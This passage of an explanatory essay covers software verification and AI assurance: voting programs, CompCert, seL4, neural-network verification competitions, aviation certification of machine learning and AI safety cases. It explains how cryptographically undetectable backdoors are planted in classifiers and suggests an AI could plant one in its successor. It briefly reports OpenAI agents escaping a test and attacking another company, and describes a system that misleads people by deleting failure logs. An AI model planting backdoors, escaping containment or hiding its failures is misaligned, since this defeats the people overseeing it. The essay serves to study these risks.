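| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |

Voting made the system about 19 times more reliable, a worthwhile gain but far smaller than the roughly 700-fold improvement an engineer would have expected by assuming that failures were independent.

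Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail on the same case. The students did not have to copy each other or make identical mistakes for it to happen. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to go wrong on the hard ones. If θ is the share of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input, then averaging over inputs gives

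chance that two programs both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the first term alone. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that a tenth of all programs fail on the hard inputs, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails once in a thousand inputs. Two programs that failed independently would fail together once in a million inputs, but two of these programs fail together once in ten thousand.

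Supporters of the method objected that the programmers were students and that professional teams would follow a stricter process. A stricter process may reduce the number of shared failures. One experiment on one problem cannot give a correction factor for other systems, but the experiment does show that nobody should multiply the failure rates of separately written programs without evidence that their failures are independent. In a more recent example of a shared failure, the Lean kernel and the separately written checker nanoda accepted the same false proof.

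### A verified compiler under random testing

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used separately written programs in a different way. They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong.

In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and turned others into programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. Here the separately written compilers did protect against one another's mistakes, since the researchers never saw a majority make the same one. Perhaps writing a compiler leaves more room for different mistakes than the students' problem did. The method would have missed any bug that all the compilers shared.

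Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote the C compiler CompCert with a proof in Coq that the compiled program behaves as the source program should. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, at first found wrong-code bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. One came from the description of the processor, which put no limit on a number that had to fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore use −44,432, although the lowest value that fits is −32,768.

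Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimising passes, which rearrange a program to make it faster, although the researchers spent about six years of processor time looking. They ran the same tests on unverified compilers and found bugs of this kind in all of them. CompCert does less optimisation than the largest compilers, so it has fewer places for bugs. The result is still some of the best evidence that the guarantees of a software proof can hold in practice, partly because the people looking for bugs had not written the proof.

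### Verified servers and a verified kernel

Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that let several computers keep consistent copies of data. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results:

- Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proven part to the network, the disk and other software. The proofs assumed that this code behaved in certain ways, and it didn't.
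- Three were in specifications. One specification left out the promise that each request takes effect exactly once, so the proof did not rule out a server that carried out the same payment twice.
- Two were in the verification tools. In one case, the tool could report success after the program that checked the proof had crashed.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, which are the rules the computers follow to agree with one another. These rules are hard to get right, so this counts in favour of the proofs. The 16 bugs they did find were in easier code that had received less attention. They then built a testing tool aimed at that code, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

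The operating-system kernel seL4 is a small program that controls a computer's memory and processor. (A proof assistant's kernel is a different thing.) In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof in Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. They had found 16 bugs by testing and using the kernel, and the proof uncovered another 144 in the C code. The developers stated in advance that the proof assumed the compiler, some hand-written machine code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. A later project removed most of the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

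The proof assumes that memory hardware keeps what the kernel stored there. In 2014 researchers described an effect called Rowhammer that can break this assumption. A program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. An attacker can use this to change data that the program has no permission to modify, even if every line of the kernel is correct.

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, exploit the way fast processors carry out instructions before they know whether they will need them. The processor discards the results it does not need, but it leaves traces that another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. The seL4 team had proved that their kernel keeps programs' data separate, but the proof excluded leaks through timing, so the attacks did not refute it. However, a user who had read "proven to keep secrets" without the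 assumptions would have wrongly expected the kernel to stop such attacks, and the developers had to add protection.

### Where the faults were

In both the experiments and the accidents, most of the important faults people found were in places the evidence did not cover. This is partly to be expected, because a fault that a check catches never causes an accident. The studies of CompCert and the distributed systems avoid much of this selection bias, because the researchers looked for bugs in both proven and unproven code. They found almost all of them in the unproven code.

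The evidence for development processes is harder to interpret. Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX do not show that DO-178C's objectives fail, because the standard assumes that the system requirements are already correct. But no experiment like Csmith's shows what the objectives achieve. The A320 case could become better evidence about the standard if investigators publish how L104 passed its reviews.

A proof that MCAS met Boeing's requirements would not, by itself, have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. The proof would have had to address a broader claim, such as "no single sensor fault can make the tail overpower the pilots". Someone could have stated that claim before 2018 and checked it without a formal proof. An engineer with the full design could probably have shown in an afternoon that it was false.

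Boeing employees hid information about MCAS, but nobody designed any of these software faults to get past a check. The test results also depend on nobody trying to defeat the check. Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, and about one in 800 made two or more programs fail together. A producer who knew those inputs could use them every time.

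## Proofs about neural networks

CompCert's developers could prove their compiler correct because people had written it, so each part had a purpose that a proof could describe. A neural network is also a program, but nobody writes most of it. Training adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers it multiplies and adds, until it gives good answers on a set of examples. The trained network is still an exact mathematical function, so people can prove things about it without knowing why it works. So far they have mostly proved simple properties of networks far smaller than the leading AI models.

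### Bounds on a very small network

Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A tiny network might take one input *x*, between 0 and 1, and compute

*y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*).

Suppose somebody wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. Testing a thousand values of *x* would leave gaps between them. Interval arithmetic, which Hales used to control rounding, covers every value at once:

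1. *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. 0.5 − *x* lies in the same range, so the second ReLU does too.
3. Their sum *y* therefore lies between 0 and 1.

This is true, but it doesn't settle whether *y* can exceed 0.6. The bound is loose because *y* could reach 1 only if *x* were 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. When *x* is at most 0.5, the first ReLU is zero and the second is at most 0.5. When *x* is at least 0.5, the reverse is true. In both cases *y* is at most 0.5, which is its true maximum.

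Another method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For *z* between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 0.5)/2. The first term is then at most *x*/2 and the second at most (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to 0.5, which proves *y* ≤ 0.5 without any splitting. In larger networks, the bound this method gives is usually somewhat above the true maximum, so the best tools combine it with splitting.

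Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with *n* of them can need up to 2^*n* pieces. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A search through all the pieces would eventually end, but it could take too long to be practical. Rice's theorem does not rule out verification here, because a network like this always finishes after a fixed number of steps. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that even simple properties of ReLU networks are NP-complete to verify. A method that was fast on every network would therefore quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

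### The ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex was the first method to prove useful properties of networks designed for a real aircraft system, ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They tried replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

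Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice for inputs between those tested.

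Reluplex looks for an input that breaks a given rule, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. On the ten rules that Katz and colleagues tried, the search typically went between 21 and 69 splits deep, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs in each network. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It proved a harder rule, about distant, slow aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

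Reluplex also found an input that exposed a fault in one network. The network should have either kept advising a weak left turn or reported that the conflict was over, but it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

These proofs concern only the network's scores. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Showing that would require combining the proofs with a model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. They also acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which made it faster but meant that they could not guarantee its answers.

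### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in a yearly competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the 24 sets. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

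| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | about 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
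| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu case, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They often needed only a few seconds, although they used a graphics processor.

For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to the pixels do not change the label. How hard it is to prove depends on how large the changes are and on how the network is built. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are particularly hard to verify because they multiply computed values by one another, which makes simple bounds loose. Size alone does not determine the difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every case for VGG-16, which has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers.

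The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component with one that was easier to verify. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The designers had also removed the images that were easiest to verify, so the tools would have done better on a random sample.

People can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained an image classifier that labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent keep their correct label when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35 per cent keep their correct label. Networks trained without regard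 to verification label well over 95 per cent of these images correctly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model still predicts the same next word, or piece of a word, after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. At one size of change, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. With a smaller safety margin it had certified 54 per cent, but some certificates issued with that margin were wrong. The researchers chose the larger margin because it produced no known errors in 450 tests, which is good evidence that the method works on similar samples, but not a proof.

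Openly released language models reached a trillion parameters in 2025, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The claims people want to prove about them are also much broader. A proof about one predicted word establishes very little about an agent that writes thousands of words, runs programs and reacts to the results.

### When the verifier is wrong

The verification tools are software and have bugs too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but Ladner and colleagues still count 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool produced 955 of them, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems designed to have counterexamples that are hard to find.

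Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, much as anyone can multiply Cole's factors. The competition has no such check for a claimed proof, so the organisers accept the claim unless another tool finds a counterexample.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT's results may be correct. But the designers of these cases had already removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" might have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

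Another tool, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds nothing close to a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet they received full marks on two sets of problems.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, is more encouraging. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it gave no answers that the organisers marked as wrong. But its users must still trust code that an AI wrote. They would not need to trust that code if Vibecheck, like SAT solvers, produced a proof that a small, separate program could check. Researchers have begun to develop such proofs, and the organisers hope to require them eventually.

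Many proof tools also assume exact real arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds each result. Two computers may even produce different outputs if they add the same numbers in different orders. If an output is very close to the permitted limit, the network can satisfy a rule in exact arithmetic but break it when run.

### Writing down what the network should do

All these properties are statements about lists of numbers, and they are easy to write down. Examples are "the output stays between 0 and 0.6" and "the lowest score is not the first one". Even rules this simple can be wrong. One of the ACAS Xu rules said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex showed that 35 networks broke it. On reflection, the fault was in the rule, and the violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly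 biased toward repeating their previous advice.

For many tasks, nobody can write a rule that defines the correct output, which is often why people train a network. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels are stop signs, for example. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if people could state mathematically what it means to be correct, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore." Researchers instead prove local robustness, which means that slight changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is still locally robust if it makes the same mistake when the pixels change slightly.

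One of the sentence classifiers in the competition detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The designers generated several rewordings of each question and used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. They drew the smallest box containing those points. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

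α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be harmless. A proof also covers only the wordings that fall inside the box, and a user may think of one that falls outside. The proof takes the 30 numbers as given and says nothing about the much larger model that produced them.

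The property "does not deceive" is far harder to state. Whether a system is lying when it reports that all the tests passed depends on what happened in the tests, what the system had recorded about them and what it expected the reader to conclude. A formal statement would need to specify which numbers inside the network amount to a belief or an intention, and researchers have no agreed way to do this.

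Researchers could prove something narrower than the absence of deception, such as "the system never reports success when the log contains a failure". A system could obey that rule and still mislead people by deleting the log. This is the problem of misformalisation again, but deception has no agreed definition to check the formal statement against, whereas mathematicians usually agree on what the formal statement of a theorem should mean.

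### Limits on what the network can do

Some researchers would rather prove limits on a network's actions than anything about the network itself. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2023, and David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general plan in 2024. Their plan combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows the AI's actions will satisfy the specification. Its main attraction is that nobody has to understand the network. A short program between a network and a drone's motors could block any command that would take the drone outside a permitted area, and the proof would hold however large or capable the network was. Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by FAR.AI. He wants people to have AI systems write programs with proofs, rather than assume they will deploy powerful networks directly.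 He reports success rates of 27 per cent in Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny, another language for verified programs, and expects them to rise quickly.

The main objection is that such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. One set of problems in the 2026 competition was about whether a network can keep a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases. To make the problems easier, the designers had replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs are about the imitation. Engineers can measure how far a real drone departs from such a model and leave a margin for error, but they can't do this for effects the model leaves out, such as the route through the package registry that OpenAI's agents used in July. Nobody has a reliable model of how people will respond to a persuasive message, so the method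 is much less useful for a system that mainly produces text.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

The competition's tools treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, and a good explanation of how they do so might make a proof shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list.

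*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation into a program that reads the network's parameters and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. They want the guaranteed figure to be close to the true accuracy and the calculation to be short. A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker or the calculation longer, but it cannot make the guarantee false, because the program has to allow for anything the explanation fails to account for.

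Suppose the lists contain four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64^4 lists, about 16.8 million. But if the network gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can treat these two steps separately. For the first step, it can compare the attention the network gives to each of only 4,096 pairs of numbers. It then has to show that the attention is strong enough, even in the worst case, for the copying step to give the right answer.

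Gross and colleagues found that the more of the network they understood, the shorter they could make the proof. They could also grade an explanation by how close the guarantee came to the network's true accuracy, which is an advantage over relying on how convincing it sounds. However, they call the evidence preliminary, and they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. Their networks had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models.

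They identified the main obstacle as *structureless errors*, small leftover effects in the network that follow no pattern they could find. Suppose 100 of these errors can each change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total change of 1. If their directions were random, they would mostly cancel, and the total would usually be around 0.1. In a network with many layers, these worst-case allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless.

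One response is to give up worst-case proof and estimate what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, is trying to make such estimates systematic and calls them *heuristic arguments*. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose a dangerous output requires two signals inside a network, and each appears on one input in a thousand. The first estimate is that the output occurs once in a million inputs. If someone then notices that both signals respond to the same word, the estimate may rise to one in a thousand.

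Knight and Leveson's experiment is a warning against assuming independence in this way. People can at least correct the assumption in a heuristic argument once they find a connection it missed, but a network might have connections that nobody has noticed.

In 2024, two of the centre's researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tried to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the scores the models compute worked better than random sampling, but searching for inputs that lead to the rare output worked better still. This is somewhat disappointing for safety, because a search doesn't help if nobody can find the dangerous inputs.

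### Backdoors that nobody can find

Whoever trains a network can deliberately make such inputs impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a customer and hides a *backdoor* in it. The classifier works normally, but the company can slightly alter any input to get the answer it wants. A bank could test its loan model on a million applications and notice nothing, while the company sold changes to a few digits in an application that turn a refusal into an approval.

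The construction uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the company's chosen answer; otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

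Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no test that runs in a reasonable time and only looks at a classifier's answers to inputs can tell the backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the backdoor's digital signatures in that time. Cryptographers widely believe this about the signatures in everyday use, but they have not proved it.

The first result applies to any classifier, but it doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the network's parameters. A second result covers testers who can see all the parameters and the training data, but only for certain simple training methods whose random numbers the company has secretly tampered with, so it doesn't prove that inspection can never find a backdoor in a large language model.

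A certifier can still reject a backdoored network despite both results. If a slight change to an input triggers the backdoor, the network is not locally robust at that input, and no sound tool can prove that it is. A certifier that rejects every network without such a proof would therefore reject this one, but with present tools it would also reject almost every large network, including those without backdoors.

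The theorem assumes that somebody planted the backdoor on purpose, and it gives no reason to expect one in a network that an honest company trained. But an AI system that trained its own successor would be in the same position as the dishonest company, and certifiers could not rely on testing the successor to find out whether the system had planted a backdoor in it.

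## Certifying how an AI system was built

When neither tests nor proofs can establish what a network will do, a certifier can still examine how it was built. DO-178C relies on this kind of evidence, but it was designed for programs that people write line by line.

Suppose a company wants a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft approaches. Its engineers collect a million pictures and mark the runway in each one. A training program then adjusts a neural network's parameters, also called weights, until the network marks the runway in nearly the same place as the engineers did. The finished product is a long list of numbers and a short program that multiplies and adds them.

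### What happens to each kind of evidence

Configuration control, which means recording exactly which version of everything went into a product, carries over best to machine learning. A team can store and fingerprint a file of weights like any other file. The record also has to cover the training images, their labels and the training settings, since changing any of them can change the weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that the European regulator EASA wants developers to document the whole path from raw data to the installed model, including any conversion along the way. If the aircraft's computer stores each weight less precisely than the training computer did, the developers have to show that the rounding does no harm.

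But the record is less informative than it would be for written code. When a programmer changes three lines, a reviewer can read them and work out what else they might affect. Retraining the runway network with some new pictures of snow could change nearly every weight, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing about what the new version does differently by comparing the old and new files.

Tool qualification applies only partly to AI training programs. A training program produces the most important part of the product, so it resembles a code generator, which needs the strictest qualification. EASA would rather examine the finished model and rely on the training tools as little as possible. A developer has to qualify the tools only if it wants to use them as evidence that the model is good. Even then, qualification would establish less than it does for a code generator, because a training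 program can carry out its algorithm perfectly and still produce a network that mistakes a motorway for a runway if the training images were inadequate for learning the difference.

Engineers need a substitute for tracing requirements to code when a system uses a neural network. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes the links between the two as broken. Engineers can trace the code that does the network's arithmetic to a description of the network, but they can't trace the network's thousands of weights to any requirement for the aircraft. If the system must find the runway in rain, conventional software might have a section of code that deals with rain, but a network has only some rainy pictures in its training data. EASA therefore asks for trace records and quality checks on the data. A reviewer can confirm that there are enough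 rainy pictures and that their labels are right, but can't tell which weights deal with rain, or whether any do.

Structural coverage becomes useless for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. This is true even of MC/DC, the strictest measure. In a network built from ReLUs, the main decision in the code is whether a number is negative. A single picture normally produces thousands of negative numbers and thousands of positive ones, so it tests both outcomes of the decision.

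The usual substitute is to test the network on pictures it did not see in training and calculate how much worse it might do in service. EASA calls for a bound of this kind. One standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²),

where *n* is the number of test pictures. With 10,000 pictures, this chance is 5 per cent when ε is about 0.012. If the network gets 1 per cent of the pictures wrong, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 2.2 per cent. That may be good enough for a system that only gives advice, but it is nowhere near the failure rates that aviation expects of its most critical software. The formula also assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of what the camera will see in service, and a team that forgot about snow will get a misleadingly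 good result.

Reviewers can't read a neural network's weights the way they read code, and nothing replaces that kind of review. They can still check the labels, the training program and the test results. EASA also asks for explanations, such as a heatmap showing which parts of a picture most affected the answer. A heatmap centred on the runway is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what rule the network is applying. Where developers cannot get full insight into the model, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

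### The limits aviation has set

Aviation engineers recognised most of these problems early. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee, which published its review of existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional methods were not enough on their own.

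The committee has since been writing a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It would add a stage for data and training between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented to the FAA, mentions about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

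The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment puts the system above Level C. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards, to a second edition.

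EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets nearly the same limits. EASA will at first accept only supervised learning that takes place before deployment, and nothing at Level A or B. A developer also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025, with a proposal that responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), this first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and was open for comment for three months. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

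The FAA is working from individual projects towards general rules. In its roadmap, it distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA can assess a learned system before approving it, and each updated version needs its own assessment. A learning system has no fixed version to assess, so someone would have to certify how it learns. The FAA treats that as a research question. In 2024, it thought international methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

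In one modest early project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function for a trial because it is only Level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network complied with the rules, including descriptions of the training data and of the conditions the network was designed for. Presumably Collins could also compare the network with the old algorithm, which gives a right answer for any flight, but there is no such algorithm for the runway detector.

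The FAA also objects to the draft standard, which is surprising because the agency approves software mainly on process evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the model itself. It wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Martyn Thomas made a similar criticism of DO-178C in 2005. The FAA could accept a weak link between process and product when reviewers could also read the product, but it has more reason to worry now that they can't.

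A large language model would fall outside all of these limits. Its weights usually stay fixed between releases, so it might count as learned AI, but developers train the leading models partly by reinforcement learning. Companies also release new versions every few months, and people want to use these models for work where mistakes are serious.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA have been exploring a way to certify systems without DO-178C's list of objectives. The developer would argue that a product has three *overarching properties*, and could use whatever evidence supports the argument:

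- *Intent:* the written definition of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what people want from it.
- *Correctness:* the product does what the definition requires, in the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- *Innocuity:* any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The first two properties, intent and correctness, are difficult to establish for the runway detector but at least familiar. Establishing intent would involve defining what counts as finding the runway, and in what weather. The evidence for correctness would come largely from test pictures.

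The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can search conventional software for code that traces to no requirement, but they can't sort a network's weights into required and unrequired ones. Weights that detect runways may also respond to a row of greenhouses, and nobody will know unless someone tests the network on a picture of greenhouses. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that engineers may be unable to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour in advance, which makes it hard to analyse how the system could fail.

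Developers who cannot prove that a large network is harmless could limit the damage with safeguards outside the network. A simple monitor might compare where the network locates the runway with the position from satellite navigation, and ignore the network if the two differ by more than 50 metres. The FAA wants to study such monitors, but asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the main system. Sometimes the backup is safe but too limited to use alone. For example, an airline could not operate with only a system that always abandons the landing.

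Innocuity would be much harder to show for a general-purpose AI model. Nobody has completely defined what such a model should do, so most of what it can do falls outside any definition. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. To show innocuity before then, OpenAI would already have to have found the abilities that made this possible and shown that they could do no unacceptable harm where it ran the agents.

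### Safety cases and outside evaluators

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a leading model. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as assurance cases arguing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

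A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants developers to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

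By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

Outsiders have also begun to examine how AI systems are built. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

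Governments have mostly focused on auditors. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators are part of its commitments under the accord. California has opted for a registry of auditors, and Illinois for audits starting in 2028.

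### Compared with aviation

Aviation has an agreed standard, so an assessor can hold any company to the same objectives. AI developers still write their own standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the company's own account of how it manages the risks that Californian and European law cover. A registry can identify qualified auditors, but without a common standard they can only check whether a company did what it said it would do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

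A more recent OpenAI proposal shows how much such a body would have to decide. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. That level would be measured partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is about as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. In aviation, the amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do, which seems a better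 approach.

The AI evaluators come closest to aviation regulators in their access, and in some ways they may see more than an FAA official usually does. But the FAA can demand any of the data, while the evaluators get what their contracts allow. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when these rules have limited its conclusions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues that these terms fall short. Even a formal right of access doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will see what it needs, as the FAA found with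 the 737 MAX.

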